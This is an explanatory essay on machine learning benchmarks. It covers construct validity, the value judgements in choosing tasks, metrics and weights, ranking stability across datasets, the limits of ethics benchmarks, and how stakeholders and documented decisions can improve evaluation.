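# Documenting value judgements and involving stakeholders in machine learning benchmarks

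## What a benchmark is and who has a stake in it

A machine learning benchmark is a dataset or set of tasks, together with a metric, used to score and compare AI systems. Benchmarking is older than modern AI. Computer buyers used benchmarks to choose between machines, and in the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a standard evaluation for speech recognition that let researchers measure small improvements often. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces this history. Benchmarks now cover school arithmetic and computer code, as well as qualities that people define very differently, such as harmlessness, bias or cultural appropriateness. The quality that a benchmark's makers set out to measure is called its construct.

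The designers of a benchmark decide which tasks to include, which answers count as good and how to combine the results into one number. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that these decisions rest partly on values.

### From a question to a leaderboard

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break it into three parts: the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match. An invented item in the same style might read: a baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 50, so how many rolls are left? The person who writes the question also stores the correct answer, 22, as its label (researchers often call this the "ground truth"). To test a model, an evaluator runs a program that sends it the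 question, extracts the final number from the reply and compares that number with the label. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The score is the share of items that match:

accuracy = number of matching answers ÷ number of items

A model that matches on 940 of 1,000 items scores 94%, and a leaderboard sorts models by such figures.

The final score leaves out a lot of information. A reply that reaches 22 through faulty reasoning gets full marks, while "twenty-two" may get none if the program looks only for digits. The benchmark name on the leaderboard may also not show exactly which test the evaluator ran. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to one version (MATH-500), one subset of its problems, one reporting source and one metric. A score of 94% on these thousand items is also only an estimate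 of how the model would do on similar questions. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Nobody disputes the label on the baker's rolls, but it is harder to agree on whether a reply is harmful. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed the creator of a mental-health benchmark, who found that even clinical psychiatrists "struggled to identify harm just within that domain". Someone has to decide what a construct like harm means before anyone can write labels for it.

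### The measurement sequence

Social scientists who measure democracy or political ideology have worked on this problem for decades. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework that Adcock and Collier published in 2001. The framework has four levels: the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements. The paper's running example is text that demeans social groups.

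The background concept is everything people might mean by the phrase, for every possible group. Systematisation narrows this to an explicit definition. The evaluators might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then search the research literature for observable signs of demeaning text, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each sign becomes an indicator, here a count of how often the pattern occurs. If c₁(x) is the count of the first pattern in an output x, and so on through K patterns, the amount of demeaning text in that output is

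D(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + c_K(x)

This sum is part of the definition, and it is debatable because it gives a comparison with an animal the same weight as a comparison with a disease.

Operationalisation turns the definition into measurement instruments. Wallach and colleagues consider having the patterns counted by sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned or crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks). Each brings different knowledge at a different cost. The annotators need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, some training, and a pilot round to expose ambiguities. Evaluators then apply the instruments to a sample of a system's outputs to obtain the measurements. The last process, interrogation, is a review of the whole sequence to check whether the measurements mean what their makers intended.

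Separating systematisation from operationalisation has a practical benefit, which is that more people can take part in the debate. A disability advocate can read a list of patterns and object that it omits a common one, calling disabled people "inspirational", but would have trouble finding that omission in scoring code. Machine-learning researchers often skip systematisation. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, offer only broad definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who built the items had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one.

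Wallach and colleagues accept that evaluators often have to go back and revise the definition because of cost and feasibility, and that persuading the field to adopt their framework "will be a lot of work". They say evaluators can use it without consulting social scientists or affected people, though they think consulting them is wise for high-stakes measurements.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a benchmark score supports the claims people make about the concept it is meant to measure. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, is an example of how this can go wrong. The model reads short scenes involving members of different social groups, then answers multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped responses. Higher accuracy should indicate a less biased model.

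Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, the opposite of what one would expect if BBQ accuracy captured bias. One plausible explanation is that picking the right option takes careful reading, so a more capable model scores better regardless of the stereotypes in its other outputs. The result does not prove that the test is broken, because benchmarks labelled "bias" may define it in different and legitimate ways, and then their rankings need not agree. But BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, and customers who read it as proof of fairness may be relying on a measure of reasoning.

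Validity depends on the claim and the setting as well as the test. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for performance on grade-school maths questions, but less clearly valid as evidence of logical reasoning. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers in their review offered any evidence of construct validity.

Wallach and colleagues also count a measurement's consequences as part of its validity. If a company suppresses text that scores as demeaning, it may also block replies to disabled people who want help writing about their own experience, so whether the measurement works depends partly on whom one asks.

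### Who wants what from a score

The people who create benchmarks want others to use them. The five safety-benchmark developers Li and colleagues interviewed hoped to guide progress and allow comparison across the industry, and one wanted to hold model developers accountable to a standard those developers had not shaped. They often did not know whether this was happening. One had posted a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but could not tell whether any model developer had adopted it.

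Some funders pay for the benchmark itself and may also have a model to test on it. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by the research organisation Epoch AI, and that neither organisation disclosed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Other funders invest in the companies that build models. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, assume in their simulation that these investors favor high scorers and so make high scores worth more, but they did not measure this.

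Annotators write and label the items. Their stake is mostly in the work itself, which Branford and Kraft describe as often poorly paid, insecure and sometimes distressing. They have limited say over the labels because the client's instructions set most of the criteria in advance.

Model developers use benchmark scores for feedback and publicity. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in research, product and policy in September 2024. When a score dropped, engineers looked for a mistake, and one interviewee called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project. A low score was more likely to stop a model than a high score was to get it released. Scores mattered more directly to academic researchers, who might not get a method published if it did not beat the benchmark. Companies also use high scores as advertising, and some have embellished theirs. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief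 AI scientist, admitted that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit".

Buyers want to know whether a model is good enough for their own purpose. Benchmark scores appeal to them because they cannot easily inspect a model's abilities themselves. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. Yet the product staff in Hardy and colleagues' study found that public benchmarks mainly helped them see which of two models was better. Regulators have the same difficulty, with more at stake. A policy researcher in that study wanted to know what a model can do in absolute terms, which is much harder to establish than a ranking. As Dave and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act already requires providers to use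 standardised protocols to evaluate general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk.

Journalists want a short answer about how far AI has come, and a leaderboard gives them one. When they repeat it, they also spread any errors it contains.

Users want to know how a model handles cases like theirs, which an average score conceals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish a model's response to every item, so that users can check for themselves. Other people are affected by a system's results but never use it. Most of them will never see a score, but they have an interest in someone counting the errors that hurt them.

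### Experts, users and affected non-users

Calls to "involve stakeholders" often conflate three groups that NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) defines separately in *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*. Domain experts contribute knowledge of an industry or field in which people use the system. End users operate the system for their own purposes. Affected individuals and communities feel its effects directly or indirectly, but "do not necessarily interact" with it. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to revise the framework and remove, among other things, its references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

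Suppose a city adopts a language model to summarise applications for housing support. A housing lawyer knows the eligibility rules and can check whether a benchmark's labels are correct. A caseworker who reads the summaries can judge whether the test items resemble the files they see each day. An applicant doesn't use the software but knows what happens when a summary omits a disability or an eviction date, and so can argue about which errors should count most. None of them can replace the others. Similarly, a team that consults only psychiatrists about a mental-health benchmark, even ten of them, still lacks patients' views.

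One person can belong to several of these categories, and the meaning of "expert" is disputed. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) credit community members with "lived-experience expertise", meaning knowledge that goes beyond formal training or credentials. They asked blind and low-vision people in the UK how an image generator should depict a guide cane. A blind or low-vision person may also use image generators or work in assistive technology. But images that other people generate can shape how the public sees blind people, including those who have never used the software.

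### Three practices and how they are supposed to help

Reformers propose recording value judgements, involving stakeholders and auditing how people use scores. Each proposal depends on a chain of cause and effect.

To record their value judgements, a benchmark's creators write down what they meant to measure, whose definition they adopted and what they left out, for instance on a benchmark card, a short structured document. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bringing the People Back In* that such records are needed because once researchers use a dataset routinely, they forget the choices behind it and treat it as neutral. Readers can then dispute a recorded choice or conclude that the benchmark does not suit their purpose. Creators who expect such readers may choose more carefully. Decisions about AI systems should then rest on scores better suited to those decisions.

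Involving stakeholders is supposed to improve a benchmark by changing what it tests. Affected people help to write the definition of what is being measured or the rubric (the list of criteria for grading an output), so the benchmark detects failures that its makers would have missed. This changes models' scores, and perhaps their rankings, which gives developers who train for high scores a reason to fix those failures.

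In a score-use audit, an auditor compares the claims and decisions people base on a benchmark score with what the creators built the benchmark to support. If the auditor finds an unsupported claim, a company may withdraw the claim, or a buyer may ask for other evidence before deploying the system.

Any of these chains can fail at an intermediate step. Wallach and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that better measurements will inevitably improve how people build, use or regulate AI. The industry developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed said they relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) for their own safety decisions, not on published benchmarks. Where developers work this way, a community could help rewrite an entire public benchmark without changing the product that affects its members.

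## Where value judgements enter a benchmark

Before anyone runs a model, a benchmark's makers must choose the tasks, define the construct, decide what would show that the test works, pick a metric and weight the tasks. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that ethical values do and should shape these seemingly technical decisions. By ethical values they mean views about which actions and outcomes are worth pursuing, including social and political ones. They base their argument on a comparison with IQ tests, which also set standard tasks, turn performance into numbers and rank whoever takes them. They leave aside whether machines think like people.

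### Choosing the tasks

Nobody can test a model on everything. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's point that even if value-neutral facts exist, researchers have to decide which ones matter enough to look for. In computer vision, one of their examples, researchers made object recognition the standard task, although human vision involves much more. Object recognition depends on a list of correct labels, and when developers applied the same approach to photographs of people and tried to detect gender, the labels themselves were in dispute.

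SuperGLUE, a language benchmark from 2019, averages scores on eight English-language tasks into one. Its creators wanted a "simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" towards general-purpose language understanding. Critics whom Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite thought the tasks seemed to have been chosen because they were easily available, and had little connection to what specialists know about understanding language.

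Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM, 2022) starts from socially significant uses of language models, including toxicity detection, which SuperGLUE lacks. It scores each use on several metrics to keep other qualities from becoming "second-class citizens to accuracy". It calls its tasks and metrics "complex and contested social constructs", lists what is missing and promises to revise the set. Several scores per model are harder to turn into a ranking, and HELM accepts that a single number is sometimes the better choice because it simplifies decisions.

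A benchmark can give reasons for its choice of tasks and still choose the wrong ones. The HELM paper said that the validity of its datasets needed much more study. But a reader who disagrees with HELM's priorities can at least find the reasons for them and argue with those reasons. SuperGLUE gives its eight tasks equal weight in its average without explaining why they should be equally important.

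### Defining the construct

Philosophers call a concept "thick" when it both describes and evaluates something. Calling someone open-minded, for example, describes how they react to new evidence and praises them for it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that intelligence is a thick concept, whether applied to people or machines. Toxicity is thick too, since calling a comment toxic both describes its wording and condemns it. Collecting more comments won't settle where toxicity begins, because the boundary depends partly on what people find unacceptable.

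Some intelligence researchers have tried to avoid this problem by replacing the everyday concept with a statistical one. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and early in the twentieth century Charles Spearman proposed estimating g, his name for the hidden factor behind this correlation. If intelligence just means g, observation seems enough to settle what counts as intelligence.

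Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li object that g covers only the most general level of ability. Researchers also study narrower families of abilities, such as working memory, and still disagree about how many there are and what to call them. Some worry that g changes with the set of tests. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also object that a test's intended use influences what it measures. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first IQ test in 1905 to help schools pick out pupils with learning difficulties and teach them separately. British schools later used intelligence tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses and shorter, less academic ones. What a test had to detect depended on how the school planned to teach the child.

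A technical definition is still useful, because two laboratories that count the same patterns of demeaning text can compare their results, but choosing those patterns is still a value judgement. The argument from thick concepts is weaker for some constructs than for others. Addition is not a thick concept, and the answer to a sum does not depend on anyone's ethics. Values enter an arithmetic benchmark when someone decides that arithmetic is worth testing, or describes the result with a word of praise such as "intelligence".

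### Choosing a standard of validity

There are several ways to support the claim that a test measures what its makers say it does, and a benchmark can do well on one and badly on another. The table lists the ways that Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li discuss, with invented examples for a toxicity benchmark.

| Kind of validity | Evidence that would support it | Example for a toxicity benchmark |
|---|---|---|
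| Content | The items fit a coherent account of the construct | The items cover veiled insults as well as slurs |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other accepted measures | Models rank similarly on an established toxicity test |
| Hypothesis | Scores support interesting claims about the construct | Scores help explain which kinds of insult models overlook |
| Predictive | Scores go with outcomes that people associate with the construct | Forums that use high-scoring models lose fewer members to abuse |
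| Ecological | Performance carries over to real settings | Models do as well on a live forum as on the test |

Machine-learning researchers usually test a model on held-out items from the dataset they trained it on, which shows only how well it handles similar data. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li consider stopping there a value judgement, and they think a team that goes further can't avoid making more of them. Psychologists defend IQ tests by pointing out that scores predict health, education and careers, and those outcomes count as evidence because people care about them. A toxicity benchmark's makers could check scores against moderators' decisions or the experience of the people being insulted. They also have to decide whether a benchmark that works only for American English is good enough.

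According to the argument from inductive risk in philosophy, how much evidence researchers require for a claim should depend on the harm a mistake would do. No finite test proves a general claim, so researchers have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept one. If they require more, they will accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones. A team might reasonably trust a 200-item test of a model that recommends films but demand far more evidence for one that detects suicidal messages. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li say that researchers ought to take the harm into account when errors are harmful to society, and they don't regard this as a lapse in objectivity.

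Benchmark makers have to settle some questions before they have a score to report, such as whether to keep an ambiguous item or where to put the cut-off between toxic and harmless. Reporting uncertainty and leaving the decision to the people it affects works well for a final score, but less well for these earlier choices.

### Choosing the metric

Suppose two models screen 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic.

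| | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Total errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Model B | 40 | 30 | 70 | 93% |

B wins on accuracy, which treats every error as equally bad. Now suppose that missing a toxic comment is w times as bad as flagging a harmless one:

cost of A = 10w + 90

cost of B = 40w + 30

A is the better model when 40w + 30 is greater than 10w + 90, which means when w is greater than 2, so it is better for anyone who thinks a miss is more than twice as bad as a false flag. Accuracy can mislead even more than this, because a program that never flags anything matches A's 90% on these comments without catching any abuse.

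Another standard metric reverses the result without any mention of costs. The F1 score ignores the harmless comments that a model correctly leaves alone:

F1 = 2 × toxic comments caught ÷ (2 × toxic comments caught + misses + false flags)

Classifier A catches 90 toxic comments and has an F1 score of 0.643, while classifier B catches 60 and has an F1 score of 0.632. A team that reports F1 because other papers in its field do so will choose A, but a team that reports accuracy will choose B. Both may fail to notice that their choice of metric is a judgement about which errors matter.

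The people who suffer from the two errors are different. Misses hurt the targets of abuse, and false flags hurt people whose harmless comments disappear. A support forum for survivors of abuse might set w at 10, while a site for political debate might prefer 1. Evidence can inform the choice, for instance data on how many members leave after an insult, but it can't say how to weigh their departure against someone else's lost comment. (All this assumes that people agree on which 100 comments are toxic, and often they don't.)

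The makers could avoid choosing w by publishing both error counts and letting each reader apply their own w. Readers would then get two columns of results instead of a ranking. If the makers sort a leaderboard by accuracy, they have set w to 1, which counts both kinds of error equally.

The choice of test items also affects which one wins. A misses 10% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, while B's rates are 40% and about 3%. If both kept those rates on a test set where half the comments were toxic, A would win on accuracy by 90% to about 78%. A would also win on any other test set where more than about 18% of the comments were toxic. Someone who collects extra toxic comments to make the test more interesting could therefore change the winner without changing the metric.

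### Weighting the tasks

The same thing happens when makers combine whole tasks. Say model X scores 90 on mathematics and 60 on toxicity detection, and model Y scores 80 and 75. With equal weights, Y leads by 77.5 to 75, but X leads if mathematics gets more than 60% of the weight. Weighting every task equally can still favour one area. In a benchmark with seven mathematics tasks and one toxicity task, it gives mathematics seven-eighths of the total weight.

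The weights can also come from a preference chosen in advance. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) starts with a target ranking of models and fits a linear model to reproduce it from 4,364 models' answers to 21,065 existing benchmark questions. The target came from applying a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a judge, to a separate benchmark. This method avoids setting thousands of weights by hand, but someone still has to decide whose preferences the target should represent.

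*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmark* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more candidates, no general rule for combining voters' rankings can meet three modest conditions at once: the rule respects unanimous preferences, no single voter dictates the result, and the order of two candidates does not depend on how voters rank a third.

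An invented example shows how a benchmark can break the last condition. Model X ranks first on two tasks and second on a third, while model Y ranks second on the first two and first on the third, so X has the better average rank. Then someone enters two weak models, which come last on the tasks X won but place between Y and X on the third. X's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while Y's remain 2, 2 and 1, so Y now leads although neither X nor Y has changed. Averaging raw scores prevents this, but it gives tasks with widely spread scores more influence than tasks where all the models score about the same.

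Zhang and Hardt measured how strongly irrelevant changes affected seven benchmarks that use scores and eleven that use rankings. The more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more easily these changes altered the overall ranking. A benchmark maker who adds varied tasks to represent more people's priorities therefore makes the overall ranking less stable. HELM avoids some of this problem by showing several results, but a buyer who can deploy only one model still has to combine them.

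### Path dependence

Benchmarks also influence what researchers build next. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call this path dependence, meaning that early choices become hard to reverse because later work builds on them. In the IQ case, a school that gives more resources to high scorers may find that they do better later, and take this as proof that the test was right. Teachers who expect little of Black pupils may discourage them, and lower scores then seem to confirm the expectation.

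*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the need to beat existing benchmark scores the "iron rule" of machine learning. Methods that score badly attract less money and attention, so they get worse software and fewer people to improve them, and they keep scoring badly. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involved matching sequences of text, and ask how far that mix helped transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to displace other designs. Denton and colleagues note that progress on ImageNet, the image collection at the centre of the deep-learning boom of the 2010s, came to require computing power that only large technology companies and major research universities could obtain.

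Categories can also become entrenched. If developers train models to sort faces by gender according to fixed visual norms, and organisations then use those models on people, some people may change their appearance so that the software classifies them correctly. Later photographs will then fit the categories better, which will make the categories look more natural.

These mechanisms are plausible, but it's hard to say how much difference they have made. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li acknowledge that nobody knows how well Bayesian models (which update explicit probabilities) would perform after the same investment as neural networks. They see a choice between ranking methods as they are now and ranking them as they would be after equal tuning, computing power and investment. They say the scientific method doesn't settle this choice, and they don't say which option is right.

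### How much the choices change a ranking

Much of this would matter less if every reasonable set of choices produced the same ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026), from the team behind BenchHub, a system for sorting and recombining test items, looked for differences in ranking. It pooled 54 benchmarks with about 839,000 items in ten languages and used a language model to tag each item by subject, required skill and whether it was specific to a culture. The subject tags matched the reference labels 87% of the time on a validation set, so the categories are useful but not exact.

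Benchmarks with similar aims can contain very different material. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, but 25.5% of Chatbot Arena, where people ask their own questions and compare models' replies. In the Korean version of MMLU, 76.1% of questions are about science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a difference between a model's English and Korean scores may be due to the subjects as much as the language.

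The team then ran 15 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) and built test sets of 1,000 items in four ways: drawing items at random, balancing them by subject, copying the subject mix of Chatbot Arena, or copying that of MixEval, another general benchmark. They repeated the simulation 100 times. Across the four mixes, a model's accuracy varied on average by 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean, and by as much as 7.25 for one model in Korean. The team also compared each model's ranks under every pair of mixes, making 90 comparisons per language. The ranks differed significantly in 53.3% of comparisons in English and 54.4% in Korean.

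With 100 repetitions, even a small shift in rank can pass a statistical test, so "significantly" doesn't necessarily mean the shift was large. The BenchHub team accept that the broad order of a leaderboard can survive a change of mix. The differences are easier to see between subjects, with 29.5% of model pairs swapping places between science and "art and sports". They also matter near the top, where buyers look. When the team built a test set for an English legal chatbot, the top two models under the balanced mix swapped places, and another model dropped out of the top five. A buyer's choice can therefore depend on the mix, but finding out whether the new winner gives better legal help would take a trial with actual legal work.

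Research on image recognition suggests the opposite. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers collected new test images for ImageNet and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell (by 11% to 14%, according to later researchers), but the models' ranking hardly changed. This was a fairly gentle test because the new images came from a similar source and used the same categories.

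Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried a much harsher test. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, and made it as different as they could. ImageNet has 147 categories of dog and labels that people checked by hand. For ImageNot, they picked arbitrary categories that do not occur in ImageNet and chose images from the web based on their captions, with no human checking. A modern neural network that they trained to tell the two datasets apart identified an image's source correctly 97% of the time.

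They then trained nine influential designs, from AlexNet (2012) to recent ones, from scratch on the new data. To avoid nudging the results towards the ranking they already knew, they gave every design the same tuning budget, fixed in advance. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but only from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot. The nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and the size of each improvement over AlexNet was nearly identical. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that another large dataset could have led researchers to the same advances, and that clean labels may be unnecessary for comparing designs.

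This is evidence against the idea that rankings depend on every detail of a dataset, and it weakens some claims about path dependence. But all nine designs were successes of the ImageNet era, so the experiment can't show what researchers might have invented, or kept working on, if they had spent the decade on another problem. ImageNot also keeps ImageNet's task (naming what is in a picture) and metric (accuracy). The decisions with the most obvious ethical content, such as whether to classify people at all or which mistakes count most, are the same in both datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt restrict the finding to benchmarks as tools for scientific progress and warn against extending it to scores used to measure a model's abilities. For example, a regulator who required 70% accuracy would pass some designs on ImageNet and none on ImageNot, even though the rankings are identical.

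Language models are harder to compare because their developers train them on different and often secret data. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks disagreed about roughly one pair of models in four. Even the two mathematics benchmarks reached only 0.55. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training data before testing it, so that all the models were equally prepared. Average agreement rose to 0.76, or disagreement about roughly one pair of models in eight, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts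 in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on a pair of mathematics benchmarks with a method that needs no task training data.

So some of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from uneven preparation and has little to do with values or the models' different strengths. But comparing models after equal preparation is close to the hypothetical comparison that Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe, and choosing it is a judgement about what one wants to know. A company that plans to fine-tune a model should care about its potential. Someone who uses a chatbot as released gets whatever preparation it has had, and Zhang and colleagues agree that ordinary testing remains useful for models ready to deploy.

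They also found that after fine-tuning, one factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. This looks much like Spearman's g, and is open to the same old objection that the factor summarises whichever tests someone chose to include. These were mostly multiple-choice tests of language, knowledge and reasoning, taken by models of at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. None of the 24 tests measured toxicity, bias or harm, so the study doesn't show whether model rankings on those would also agree.

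Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reviews the common criticisms of benchmarks, including the ethical ones, and concedes that "all of this is true". He defends benchmarks as a way to rank models, since rankings have often carried over between datasets when scores have not. He adds that this stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. The content of a dataset may therefore matter surprisingly little when benchmark makers want to compare designs on one agreed task, but it matters much more when they combine tasks, report absolute scores or advise buyers on finished models.

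### Can anyone benchmark ethics itself?

The benchmarks discussed so far involve value judgements but are designed to measure something else. Some researchers have tried to test directly whether a system makes morally correct decisions. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that this is impossible.

The main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash: passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old, more people or fewer. A developer could use the answers as a benchmark and score a model by how closely it matches the average player. But that score would only measure agreement with the people who played, and their stated choices don't establish what anyone ought to do.

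The dilemmas are also a poor source of labels, because a benchmark needs right answers and the dilemmas are designed not to have any. Philosophers use them to find out where moral theories disagree. In one well-known case, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a bystander into its path. Some utilitarians would push, because they want the best overall outcome, but Kantians would refuse, because they hold that nobody may use a person merely as a means.

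LaCroix and Luccioni then argue that any benchmark of ethics needs moral facts to check answers against, and some way for people to know them. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. Some think moral claims express attitudes, and others think they are all false. Even if moral facts exist, a deployed system will meet endless rare situations that no dataset covers, and mistakes there can do serious harm. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because that forces people to say whose values they mean.

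Defenders of ethics benchmarks have some good replies. Most test items need not be dilemmas. People with opposed theories can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help a stalker find someone's new address, and LaCroix and Luccioni themselves note that rival theories often recommend the same action. The argument from rare situations seems to prove too much, since it applies equally to tests of medical advice or driving, which people find informative despite their gaps. It is a good reason to make modest claims about what a score means and to use stricter tests where mistakes are dangerous, but it doesn't show that a limited test measures nothing.

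A benchmark can also check a model against a written standard, such as a hospital's confidentiality rules, without any theory of moral truth. LaCroix and Luccioni could accept that, provided the makers name the standard and don't call the result "ethical". Their objection is strong against a leaderboard of the most moral models but much weaker against a test of compliance with stated rules. Their own alternative also depends on a contested premise, that values are relative, which they take as clear. Someone who believes in objective moral facts may well believe in objective values too.

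Rebecca Johnson's *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a model's values instead of grading them. Her World Values Benchmark uses questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, family and freedom. She estimates how likely a model is to give each possible answer and compares that distribution with the answers from each country. On whether respondents would object to having homosexual neighbours, the model she tested, Google's PaLM, was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands. PaLM dates from 2022, so this result is weak evidence about current systems. The method doesn't need a correct answer, but someone still has to choose the questions. It is also sensitive to wording, so Johnson averages over several versions of each question. A developer who wants to know what to change in a model will have to add a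 value judgement, which the benchmark deliberately leaves out.

### What can still be neutral

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li don't think the value judgements in a benchmark reduce its results to opinion. They distinguish ethical values from epistemic values, such as accuracy and consistency, which help people find the truth. Present-day defenders of value-neutral science accept that evidence alone can't settle which theory is correct, but they allow only epistemic values to help decide. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want both kinds of value to guide the background decisions about tasks, validity and path dependence. Once those decisions are made, they say, only epistemic values should determine what the results show.

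In the toxicity example, a forum's members might decide that a miss is three times as bad as a false flag. A's weighted errors then total 120 and B's total 150, so A does better, and disliking A's developer would not justify changing that result. Relabelling inconvenient comments or leaving out unwelcome results would be cheating, whatever the motive. Anderson's work on IQ, which they take as a model, gives values and evidence the same separate roles. She makes an ethical choice in wanting research to ask what stops members of disadvantaged groups from developing their abilities, but she wants the evidence to determine the answer.

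The two stages overlap in practice. Benchmark makers run pilots, see scores and go back to change definitions, items and weights, often for good reasons. If a team raises the penalty for a miss from two to three after seeing early results, it may have listened to the targets of abuse, or it may have wanted a different winner. Outsiders can't tell which from the final benchmark. They would need to know what the team first decided and why it changed its mind, which is one reason to record the decisions.

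## How value judgements are written down, and how often

A team that counts a missed toxic comment as three times as bad as a false flag can report this in half a sentence. Readers then know how the scoring works, but not whether the weight suits their own forum or whether the team picked it because a favoured model did better that way. To judge that, they need to know how the team chose the weight.

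### What a useful record contains

A good record of a value judgement includes the decision, the alternatives the team rejected, the reason, who decided, who paid for the work and which uses the team rules out. Here is an invented entry for the toxicity benchmark.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | A missed toxic comment counts as three errors and a false flag as one. |
| Alternatives rejected | Equal weights; a weight of 2, which we used in the pilot. |
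| Reason | Forum members who had been targets of abuse said they would accept more wrongly removed comments to avoid further insults. The moderators preferred 2, because they have to answer complaints about removals. |
| Who decided | Four researchers, after meeting twelve members and three moderators. We had already seen the pilot scores: classifiers A and B tied at a weight of 2, and A leads at 3. |
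| Who paid | The company that owns the forum. It currently uses classifier A. |
| Uses ruled out | Choosing a model for political debate sites; claiming that a high-scoring model is "safe". |

Because the entry includes the rejected weight, readers can redo the sum. In the earlier example, the classifiers tie at 110 weighted errors when misses count double, so raising the weight to 3 decided the winner. The team also admits that it had seen the pilot scores and that its funder uses the winning model. These facts don't make 3 the wrong weight, and the members may have an excellent reason for it, but a buyer who distrusts the funder can also check the results with a weight of 2. The owner of a political debate site can see from the entry that they should look for another benchmark.

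A team makes hundreds of small choices and can't write an entry for each. A sensible limit is to record a choice when reasonable people might have made it differently and it could change the ranking or who suffers from the errors. Under this rule, the team would record the weight but not the file format.

Naming the people who made a value judgement can be awkward. Social scientists sometimes publish a positionality statement describing how their background and experience may have influenced their work. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices, but they left positionality statements out of the scoring to avoid pressing developers to reveal sensitive personal information. It is often enough to give the roles of the people who decided and how many there were, as in the sample entry.

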